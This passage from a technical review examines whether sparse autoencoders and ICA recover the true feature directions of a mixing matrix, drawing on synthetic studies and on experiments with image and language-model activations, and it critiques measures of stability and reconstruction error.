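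The theorem also implies a stronger result, that the gradient divided by $k/m$ tends to zero as $m$ grows. In Rangamani and colleagues' table, this ratio falls from 3.3 to 2.0 at $p = 0.01$ but rises from 1.4 to about 4 at $p = 0.1$. The rise doesn't refute the theorem, because the table covers only a finite range of $m$ and the theorem concerns a limit. The simulation also departs from the theorem's conditions. With $n$ fixed at 100, the coherence of random columns rises with $m$, whereas the theorem requires it to fall. The simulation uses a different bias too. In the smallest setting, the theorem's formula gives a bias of about 16, which is larger than any source, so practically no unit would switch on. Rangamani and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.3 where the formula has 2, which let the units recover much of the support.

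They also plotted the loss along a line through $A$ in a random direction. The loss was lowest at $A$, which they take to suggest a local minimum. But for $m = 256$ the weights have 25,600 coordinates, and a random line in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. If the true minimum were a few degrees from $A$, the loss along nearly every such line would still look lowest at or very near $A$. The plots are therefore equally compatible with a minimum at $A$ and with the small biases calculated for the tied autoencoder in an earlier section.

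With $p = 0.3$, or about five active sources, the loss was flat around $A$. Rangamani and colleagues suspect that the bias had made every feature inactive there. The output would then be zero for every input, and the gradient would vanish even if the autoencoder had not recovered $A$.

Training can also do well on its own objective without recovering $A$. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* reports an experiment on 10,000 samples from a mixture of ten Gaussians in 784 dimensions, with the ten means as the columns of $A$. Each sample has one active source of size 1, plus noise, and with only ten columns $A$ is far from overcomplete. A tied autoencoder with ten ReLU units started from a perturbed copy of $A$, from the ten leading principal components or from random weights, and was trained for 50 steps of gradient descent, with the bias halved at each step.

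When the noise was small, the loss fell to a low level from all three starts. But the weights that started at the principal components or at random values did not match the means, even after the best reordering of the columns. The paper's theorem covers only starts near $A$, so this failure does not contradict it.

The true matrix $A$ would have had a very low loss in this experiment. Random means in 784 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so crosstalk at $A$ adds only about 0.003 to the loss once the biases have shrunk, compared with about 0.04 from noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate. Recovery therefore failed because of the optimisation, or possibly because other matrices have nearly the same loss, and not because the loss penalised $A$. In either case, an analyst could not have told from the falling loss alone that the columns were wrong.

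### The wrong number of active features

TopK autoencoders need a preset number of active features, usually called L0. Researchers often choose it by weighing sparsity against reconstruction error, as if any sufficiently low value would work. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this assumption on data with known features. They mostly used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of samples, so L0 is an average and can be fractional. They trained on 15 million samples in batches of 500, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain errors.

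Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use perpendicular features, and fewer of them than dimensions, so neither crosstalk nor overcompleteness affects the results. In the smaller test, five features in 20 dimensions are each active 40 per cent of the time, so two are active on average. The first is positively correlated with the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder recovered all five directions. With L0 set to 1.8 and training started at the exact solution, the weights moved away from it. The columns for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no components of one another. When the correlations were made negative, the added components became negative too.

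This pattern follows from the last section's formula for the best decoder, in which code errors correlated with the codes distort the columns. Correlation is the right measure because the decoder bias absorbs the averages. If the autoencoder has to leave out the shared feature in some samples, and feature 1 tends to be active in those samples, including part of the missing feature in column 1 can reduce the error.

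In the larger test, 50 features in 100 dimensions have random correlations, and 11 are active on average. The autoencoder recovered every feature at an L0 of 11. At 18 it found many correct columns and some mixtures, and at 5 every column was a mixture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder from the true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the dictionary learned at that L0. They also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. The failure comes from the objective, so selecting the model with the lower reconstruction error would make recovery worse.

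In a further experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually changed L0 to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and held it there for another 5,000. Training still found the correct features when L0 started at 20, but ended with many incorrect ones when it started at 2, although the final objective was the same. The mixtures learned at low L0 appear to be a local minimum that training could not leave.

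The sources in these tests are correlated, while ICA assumes that they are independent. BatchTopK acts much like a single threshold, so whether it drops a weak source depends mainly on that source's own size, and independence removes most of the benefit of mixing sources. This does not hold for ordinary TopK, which drops a source when enough stronger ones are active in the same sample. The omission is therefore correlated with the other codes even if the sources are independent.

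Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a diagnostic for data without a known answer: the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns. Over five seeds, it was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. They reason that mixing true columns together makes the decoder columns more alike. This argument is compelling when the true columns are perpendicular. If they are not, the smallest average cosine could belong to a dictionary more spread out than $A$, as happens with the angle penalties.

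### Accurate reconstruction from diffuse features

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated data from a heavily overcomplete mixing matrix with 256 random unit columns in 64 dimensions. Each source is active with probability 1/32, so about eight are active at once, and active sources have sizes between 1 and 2. In some settings, a share of the sources are nested in pairs, so that one is active only if the other is. The autoencoder has ReLU units, untied weights and an L1 penalty. Recovery requires each of the 256 true columns to have its own learned column with a cosine of at least 0.95.

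Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders in ten settings, with 20 starts each, using 262,144 samples and 200,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent. None recovered the dictionary. The following results are for 256 features with half of the possible pairs nested. The weight $\lambda$ is converted to this report's convention.

| Reconstruction weight $\lambda$ | Median best cosine | True columns matched at 0.90 or better (of 256) | Share of features active |
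|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 1,667 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 29% |
| 500 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 30% |
| 167 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 45% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 48% |

A random dictionary of this size would have a median best cosine of about 0.34, so training moved the features towards the true columns but left them far away. The codes were 12 to 20 times denser than the sources, of which 2.4 per cent are active. Plascencia counts any activation above $10^{-8}$ as active, so some of this density may come from negligible values. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. Across the ten settings, the reconstruction loss (half the squared error) was at most 0.0056 per sample, for data with an average squared length of up to about 19. Plascencia calls this combination the diffuse phase.

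With fully independent sources and $\lambda = 50$, the median best cosine was 0.58 and no column reached 0.90, so nesting was not the cause of the poor recovery. Doubling the number of features to 512 helped more, but still at most 3.6 per cent of the true columns had a distinct match at 0.95.

To check the optimiser, Plascencia continued the best setting to 400,000 steps, which changed the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Training with small random batches, as practitioners do, reached 0.739 in about one sixty-fourth of the time. Plascencia then used this faster method on all 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and width, with 20 starts each. None of these 3,300 runs recovered the dictionary, although a third of them had only 128 features and could not have done so. All the runs share one true matrix, so they test many starts and settings but provide little evidence about other matrices.

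Plascencia leaves open whether the cause is the one-layer encoder, the data distribution, the finite sample or the optimisation path. A rough calculation for independent sources suggests that it is the encoder, and therefore the objective that includes it. Suppose the encoder's rows are the true columns. The eight or so active sources then produce crosstalk in each silent feature with a standard deviation of about 0.54, while the active sources can be as small as 1. With a threshold of 1, about eight of the 248 silent features switch on by mistake in a typical sample, and a fifth of the active ones stay off. Untying the encoder reduces the crosstalk variance by only about a quarter. The missing sources alone would add more than 1 to the loss.

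As shown earlier, any orthonormal basis together with its negatives reconstructs all data perfectly with ReLU units, even if it is unrelated to the sources. Here it needs only 128 features. Its codes sum to about 27 per sample, whereas the true sources sum to 12. The L1 penalty in Plascencia's loss has a weight of at most 0.01, so the total loss of the arbitrary basis is at most 0.27. If the encoder could return the true sources, the true dictionary would have a lower loss, 0.12 at the maximum weight. With a thresholded linear code, the true dictionary has a much higher loss than the arbitrary basis.

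In such a basis, exactly half of the features are active in every sample. The 48 per cent in the last row of the table is close to that, which suggests that the trained encoder works almost linearly and that its ReLU units mainly separate positive from negative outputs. The calculation does not rule out a better encoder for the true dictionary. Starting training at $A$ would test this directly, as would replacing the encoder with an iterative one like the five-pass design of Nelson and colleagues.

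### L1 and TopK on the same data

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared the two common sparsity mechanisms on a smaller problem. A toy network compressed 32 sparse inputs into 8 dimensions, and its weights served as the mixing matrix. The network kept 22 inputs and shrank the columns of the other ten almost to zero. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 features on the 8-dimensional vectors, with three seeds per setting, and counted a column as recovered if some feature had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it.

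| Method | Average active features | Reconstruction loss | Share of 22 columns recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weakest penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, $k=13$ | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| TopK, $k=9$ | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK, $k=6$ | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK, $k=4$ | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

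Within each method, recovery rises with the loss, so the autoencoder with the best reconstruction has the worst dictionary. The lowest recovery values in the table are no better than chance. With 128 random features in 8 dimensions, the probability that at least one lies within 26 degrees of a given column of the mixing matrix is about 0.11.

For large $k$, the objective explains this. If a dictionary's columns surround the origin, any vector in 8 dimensions is a non-negative combination of at most eight of them. Once the code may use eight or more features, an ideal encoder could therefore reconstruct the data perfectly with almost any dictionary of 128 columns, and the squared error does not favour the true one. Each input is active 5 per cent of the time, so on average only about 1.1 of the 22 represented inputs are active. Recovery improved as $k$ decreased towards this number, in line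 with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results for an L0 that is too high. Their results also suggest that recovery could worsen again at values below 4, which Bal's table does not include.

At about four active features, TopK recovered all 22 columns in every run, while L1 recovered 77 per cent with a standard deviation of 11 points. TopK also had the lower loss. To find out why, Bal fixed which features were active and refitted only the sizes of their codes. This closed 91 per cent of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap and raised its codes by 22.5 per cent, whereas the TopK codes hardly changed. Shrinkage therefore accounts for most of L1's extra error, but refitting the codes does not change the dictionary, so the test does not explain why L1 missed some columns. The experiment used three seeds and did not compare the losses at the true dictionary, so the cause could be either the penalty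 or the optimisation.

Bal also checked whether a matched feature responds to its source. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched features never activated when their source was present. In a degraded one, 17 of 22 never did, including some with a cosine of almost exactly 1. This is partly because the toy network stores some pairs of inputs as opposite columns. The absolute cosine matches one learned feature to both members of a pair, but the feature's non-negative code can respond to only one. Such a match is still correct for estimating $A$ up to sign.

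## Evidence from images and language models, where the mixing matrix is unknown

Nobody knows the true $A$ for photographs or language-model activations, and the model $x = As$ may be wrong, so experiments on these data cannot measure the angle between a learned column and a true one. Researchers have instead tested whether the features help a classifier, whether the dictionary contains duplicates, whether repeated training runs agree, and whether different methods find the same features. These tests cannot establish that an estimator is consistent, though some can provide evidence against consistency.

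### The 2011 experiments on images and video

Le and colleagues trained ICA and RICA on 20,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from 11 photographs. They used both raw patches and patches roughly whitened by the 1/f method, a fixed filter that offsets the usual fall in an image's power at finer detail. ICA learned noisy filters from both versions, while RICA's filters had visible structure. Le and colleagues also report that RICA's outputs had higher kurtosis, but they don't give the values. High kurtosis is associated with sparse outputs, which the penalty favors whether or not the filters are correct, as in the two-speaker example without whitening.

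They then timed RICA against score matching on patches of the same size:

| Features per dimension | Score matching | RICA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 4 | 65,000 seconds | 1,600 seconds |
| 6 | 180,000 seconds | 3,700 seconds |

At the largest size, RICA took about an hour and score matching took two days. But the two methods minimise different functions, so their run times don't show which one ends closer to $A$. Both runs stopped when the weights changed by less than $10^{-6}$, which can also happen in one of the flat valleys that RICA's reconstruction term has when $m > n$.

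The amount of data was small for a test of recovery. A six-times overcomplete model has 1,536 features in 256 dimensions, or about 393,000 weights. Livezey and colleagues used ten samples per weight in their synthetic tests, and matching that ratio here would take 3.9 million patches.

Le and colleagues tested classification on STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes with only 500 labelled training images per class. They used RICA to learn 1,600 features from 100,000 unlabelled patches and reached 52.9 per cent accuracy on the test images. The best published result, 51.5 per cent, came from K-means, an algorithm that sorts patches into clusters and uses the cluster averages as features. They describe the difference as within the error bars. K-means does not fit a mixing model, so RICA's similar accuracy is not evidence that its features are the columns of a mixing matrix. In a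 further test, accuracy rose with the number of features and was highest at eight times overcomplete, but a classifier can benefit from having more features than the data have sources.

The video result concerns independent subspace analysis (ISA), a relative of RICA that puts features into small groups and applies the sparsity penalty to each group's combined output, $\sqrt{\sum_j (w_j^\top x)^2}$. Le and colleagues replaced the orthogonality constraint in an existing ISA system with RICA's reconstruction cost and left the rest unchanged. On Hollywood2, a set of film clips labelled by action, mean average precision rose from 53.3 to 54.6 per cent. They attribute the gain to features within a group no longer having to be orthogonal.

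This experiment could not have tested the recovery of individual columns even if $A$ had been known. Rotating the features within a group changes neither the group's output nor $W^\top W$, so the objective stays the same. At best, ISA determines the subspace that each group spans.

### Near-duplicate filters

Le and colleagues checked for degenerate features by fitting a Gabor function, a wave that fades out away from its centre, to each filter in a dictionary four times overcomplete. They plotted the fitted frequencies and orientations, found that these covered a broad range, and concluded that the features had not degenerated.

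They also tried the reconstruction cost in a network where each feature takes input from only a small region of the image. An earlier version had made features orthogonal only if they shared a region, and features in neighbouring regions often learned the same edge at the same place. The reconstruction cost, which covers all regions together, spread the edges more evenly. It does not rule out duplicates, because a repeated basis can have an equally low cost.

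Livezey and colleagues measured the angles between filters in dictionaries trained on whitened 8 by 8 patches of natural images. The dictionaries were twice overcomplete, with unit-length filters and the same level of sparsity for each angle penalty. RICA's L2 cost gave more pairs of filters at small angles than the other penalties and tended to produce duplicates. The L4 cost gave the lowest coherence.

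The filters looked similar under all the penalties. Livezey and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to them and plotted position, orientation, size and wavelength. These plots also looked similar, although the dictionaries differed greatly in coherence. The points in such a plot can cover the whole range of orientations and frequencies even if many pairs nearly coincide, so the 2011 plot could not have ruled out duplicates.

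An exact duplicate is an error if $A$ is identifiable, since no two of its columns are then parallel, but a near-duplicate might be correct, because two true columns can lie close together. The disagreement between penalties is stronger evidence of error. They gave different dictionaries from the same data at the same sparsity, so at most one of them can be close to $A$. L4 spreads features apart with or without data, so the low coherence of its dictionary doesn't show that it is the right one. Perhaps none is right, since Livezey and colleagues consider it unlikely that image patches come from a simple ICA model.

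### Tied weights in language-model autoencoders

Some of the first sparse autoencoders for language models had tied weights. Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs with an L1 penalty and unit-length rows. This is RICA with a ReLU, a bias and fixed feature lengths. The design has half as many weights as an untied one and gives a single matrix to read as the estimate of $A$.

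*Towards Monosemanticity*, published the same year by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, used separate matrices for the encoder and decoder, and most later sparse autoencoders do the same. In the two-column example, the tied estimate was biased because the same matrix had to both estimate the sources and reconstruct the data from them. Separate matrices avoid that compromise, though some crosstalk remains when $m > n$.

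Some sparse autoencoders use tied weights only as a starting point. A widely used recipe for TopK autoencoders, from Gao and colleagues' *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then trains the two separately. Nelson and colleagues, who follow this recipe, describe the initial encoder as an approximate left inverse of the decoder, which has no exact left inverse when $m > n$.

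Because $A$ is unknown in a real language model, nobody can check whether untying the weights moves the decoder closer to it. A lower reconstruction error would not show that it does, since in several of the synthetic experiments the dictionary with the lower error was the worse estimate of $A$.

### What disagreement between runs rules out

Researchers who don't know $A$ can repeat training with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights, and compare the learned features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Features also differed across seeds at several layers of three models, on two datasets and with several autoencoder designs.

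Both runs use the same loss and data. If that loss has a single global minimum, apart from the order of the features, at least one run did not reach it. Their disagreement is therefore evidence against the training procedure, but it does not show whether the global minimum is at $A$.

A short calculation shows how much it rules out. Let $r_j$ be the probability that a run recovers column $j$, closely enough that two successful runs would count as sharing it. The seeds are independent, so both runs recover it with probability $r_j^2$. If the dictionary has as many features as $A$ has columns, the expected shared fraction $f$ satisfies

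$$f \;\geq\; \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m r_j^2 \;\geq\; \Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m r_j\Big)^2.$$

With $f = 0.30$, a run recovers on average at most $\sqrt{0.30}$, or 55 per cent, of the columns, and it can reach this limit only if every shared feature is a true column.

The bound fails if the dictionary is much too wide. If $A$ had fewer than about 39,000 columns (30 per cent of 131,000), every run could recover all of them and still differ in its remaining features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one appears in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable features had little effect, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the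 text.

But a feature can be stable and important without being a column of $A$. The leading principal components of a dataset reappear in every analysis and account for most of its variance. In the three-speaker example, one of them was not a column of $A$.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data in which a true feature occupies a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction. Different runs found the same subspace but divided it into different features. This resembles the case of two Gaussian sources, where any rotation in their plane fits equally well. If real activations contain such subspaces, there is no unique set of columns within each subspace for any method to estimate, so some of the disagreement between runs comes from the data and not from poor optimisation.

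Song and colleagues (2025) find more agreement, and argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that TopK dictionaries can be stable. They match the columns of two dictionaries one to one and average the cosines. This average does not show how the error is distributed. A value of 0.8 could mean that four fifths of the matched pairs are identical and the rest perpendicular, or that the columns in every pair are 37 degrees apart. In the second case, at least one column in each pair is 18 degrees or more from any true column they are both supposed to estimate.

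Nelson and colleagues measured the agreement between runs in both codes and dictionaries. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 features, 40 of them active, on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and from DINOv2, an image model. The overlap in the table is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The inputs have unit length, so an error of 0.15 is 15 per cent of an input's squared length.

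| Model and autoencoder | Average cosine of matched columns | Overlap of active features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK with angle penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Pythia-160M, the same with five-pass encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.217 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.235 |
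| DINOv2, AbsTopK with angle penalty | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.237 |
| DINOv2, the same with five-pass encoder | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.191 |

On Pythia, allowing negative codes raised the overlap between runs from 0.40 to 0.63, which means they shared about 31 of the 40 active features instead of about 23. The angle penalty improved the codes on DINOv2 but not on Pythia.

The five-pass encoder gave almost perfect agreement on synthetic data, but on both real models it gave the lowest agreement despite also giving the lowest error. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Another possible reason for the low agreement is that the activations are not sums of 40 columns from a fixed dictionary, in which case many dictionaries could fit about equally well. Either way, the errors are far above the level at which the theory of the identifiable autoencoder guarantees agreement.

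These differences hardly affected how well the features identify known concepts. When Nelson and colleagues tested this using a few features from the Pythia autoencoders, accuracy was between 90.6 and 90.9 per cent for all four designs. A researcher who compared only these accuracies would not notice that one design shares 31 of its 40 active features between runs and another shares only 22.

### Agreement without recovery

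Nelson and colleagues recomputed the AbsTopK codes on Pythia with orthogonal matching pursuit, the slower method that had brought the codes into agreement on synthetic data. On Pythia, the overlap instead fell from 0.63 to 0.40. This may be because two similar one-layer encoders make similar mistakes, so their codes agree more than those a better solver finds for the same two dictionaries.

A synthetic experiment makes such errors visible, because it can compare each run with the truth as well as with other runs. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, drew 100 random columns in 80 dimensions and generated samples with five active non-negative sources, some of them much more frequent than others. They compared an ordinary TopK autoencoder with Matryoshka autoencoders, which divide the features into nested groups and train each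 group to reconstruct the data without the later features. Their own ordered autoencoder imposes this on every initial stretch of the feature list, so that each feature has a definite place in the order. They trained ten runs of each:

| Autoencoder | Average cosine between runs | Average cosine with the true columns | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
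| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

If each learned column has cosine $c$ with its true column, and the errors of different runs point in unrelated directions, then matching columns from two runs have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other. For the ordered autoencoder this predicts $0.81^2 \approx 0.66$, which is what Wang and colleagues found. Columns from different runs of the ordinary autoencoder are closer to each other than to the true columns, so their errors must be related. Perhaps every run assigns several features to the same frequent sources. The ordinary autoencoder agrees across seeds more than either Matryoshka version but is no closer to $A$.

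The losses suggest that the ordinary runs had also stopped short of their minimum. The ordered autoencoder's reconstruction error was less than a third of theirs. If the networks have the same architecture, the ordinary autoencoder could have used the same weights, and its loss would have been lower with them.

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that the ordered objective has its global minimum exactly at the true dictionary. The proof wrongly assumes that any remaining reconstruction error must be correlated with the last feature's code, and the claim itself fails when non-negative sources occur together. Tilting column 1 of the true dictionary by a small angle $\varepsilon$ towards the columns of sources that occur with source 1 raises the full reconstruction error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. It also lowers the error of feature 1 on its own, which the ordered objective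 includes, in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The true dictionary is therefore generally not a critical point, and better optimisation would not bring the estimate to $A$.

Ordering the features gave only a partial gain on language models. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. The ordered autoencoder's early features agreed well across seeds, but its later features agreed less, and its average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower than that of both Matryoshka versions.

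They also compared runs on two different text collections, using the smaller Pythia-70M. Agreement was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than between runs on the same collection. The drop could come from sources that only one collection contains, or from biased estimates. If every source occurs in both collections, a correct estimate of a fixed $A$ would not depend on how often each source is active, but a biased estimate would, as the calculated examples with unequal frequencies showed.

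When two ordered runs on different collections started from the same random weights, their agreement rose to about 0.8 and the order of their features matched almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later features had barely moved from their starting values. This would raise the agreement, because the two dictionaries were identical before training.

Constraining the dictionary can raise agreement in a similar way. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues require every column to lie in the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of data points. Nelson and colleagues report that this improved stability. The constraint leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, so runs can differ less, even if it excludes $A$. For instance, if two non-negative sources never occur separately, the column of either one may lie outside the hull.

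A method that is more stable across seeds is not necessarily more accurate. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 autoencoders agreed across seeds better than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, but in Bal's synthetic comparison, TopK recovered more of the true mixing matrix's columns than L1.

### Ordinary ICA on the same activations

If two quite different methods found the same features, a bias specific to one method would be less likely to explain them. Cunningham and colleagues included ICA among their baselines, using a standard software library. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that the standard implementation is unreliable on language-model activations, and they developed a more robust procedure.

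They collected a million activation vectors per layer from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they scaled every vector to unit length, subtracted the mean, whitened the result and ran FastICA with the $\log\cosh$ function. They accepted a solution if all its components had converged or, failing that, if 95 per cent had. Otherwise they halved the number of components and tried again. On GPT-2 Small, 2 of 12 layers met the strict criterion without the length scaling and 8 met it with the scaling. The 95 per cent rule raised this to 10.

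The scaling changes the model being fitted. If $x = As$, dividing $x$ by its length multiplies all the sources in that sample by the same factor. This factor depends on every source, so the scaled sources are no longer independent. But the scaling does not change the direction of $x$, so before centring, a sample with one active source still points along that source's column of $A$.

The method keeps reading and writing apart. If $K$ is the whitening matrix and $U$ the rotation that FastICA finds, the rows of $UK$ read the components from the data, and the columns of its pseudo-inverse estimate the columns of the mixing matrix. Liu and Han compared each of these columns with every decoder column of a public sparse autoencoder for the same layer and recorded the largest absolute cosine. They print three examples per model, with the lowest, median and highest values from a random sample of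 components:

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The typical match has a cosine of 0.44, which is well above chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the best of 30,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with a given component. But a cosine of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees, and the best match in the table is 41 degrees away. None of the matches would pass the thresholds of 0.90 or 0.95 that the synthetic studies use for recovery.

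Matched features behave somewhat alike. For each sampled component, Liu and Han took the text on which it was strongest and checked whether the nearest autoencoder feature was active there. The feature was active in all the median and highest examples and inactive in all the lowest ones.

As with K-means in 2011, dictionaries can be similarly useful without having similar columns. The angles between the ICA and autoencoder dictionaries are large, yet ICA was competitive with the public autoencoders when classifiers could use only a few features. Human annotators also labeled 142 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components, 127 of them with high confidence.

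Liu and Han also found that autoencoder columns have higher kurtosis than random directions, although the autoencoder's training objective does not include kurtosis. This supports the assumption behind ICA that some directions in the activations are unusually non-Gaussian. ICA's directions had even higher kurtosis, as expected from a method that searches for non-Gaussian directions.

Ordinary ICA returns at most $n$ components, so it cannot estimate an overcomplete $A$. The poor match is therefore not evidence against the autoencoders as estimators of such a matrix. For GPT-2 Small, $n$ is 768 and the public dictionary has more than 29,000 features, so the comparison could check fewer than 3 per cent of them at best.

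Those $n$ components don't have to be true columns either. In the example of two microphones and three speakers, the whitened columns lie 60 degrees apart, but ICA must return two perpendicular directions. If the speakers talk one at a time and equally often, the absolute-value penalty is lowest when one component lies along a column and the other is perpendicular to it. The second component is then 30 degrees from the nearest columns. Each speaker gives one such solution, and all three have the same penalty, so different runs can return different solutions even with unlimited data.

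A dictionary with all three true columns would match that second component with a cosine similarity of only 0.87. A dictionary with ICA's two directions and an arbitrary third would match both components perfectly, even though it could lack the columns for two of the three speakers.
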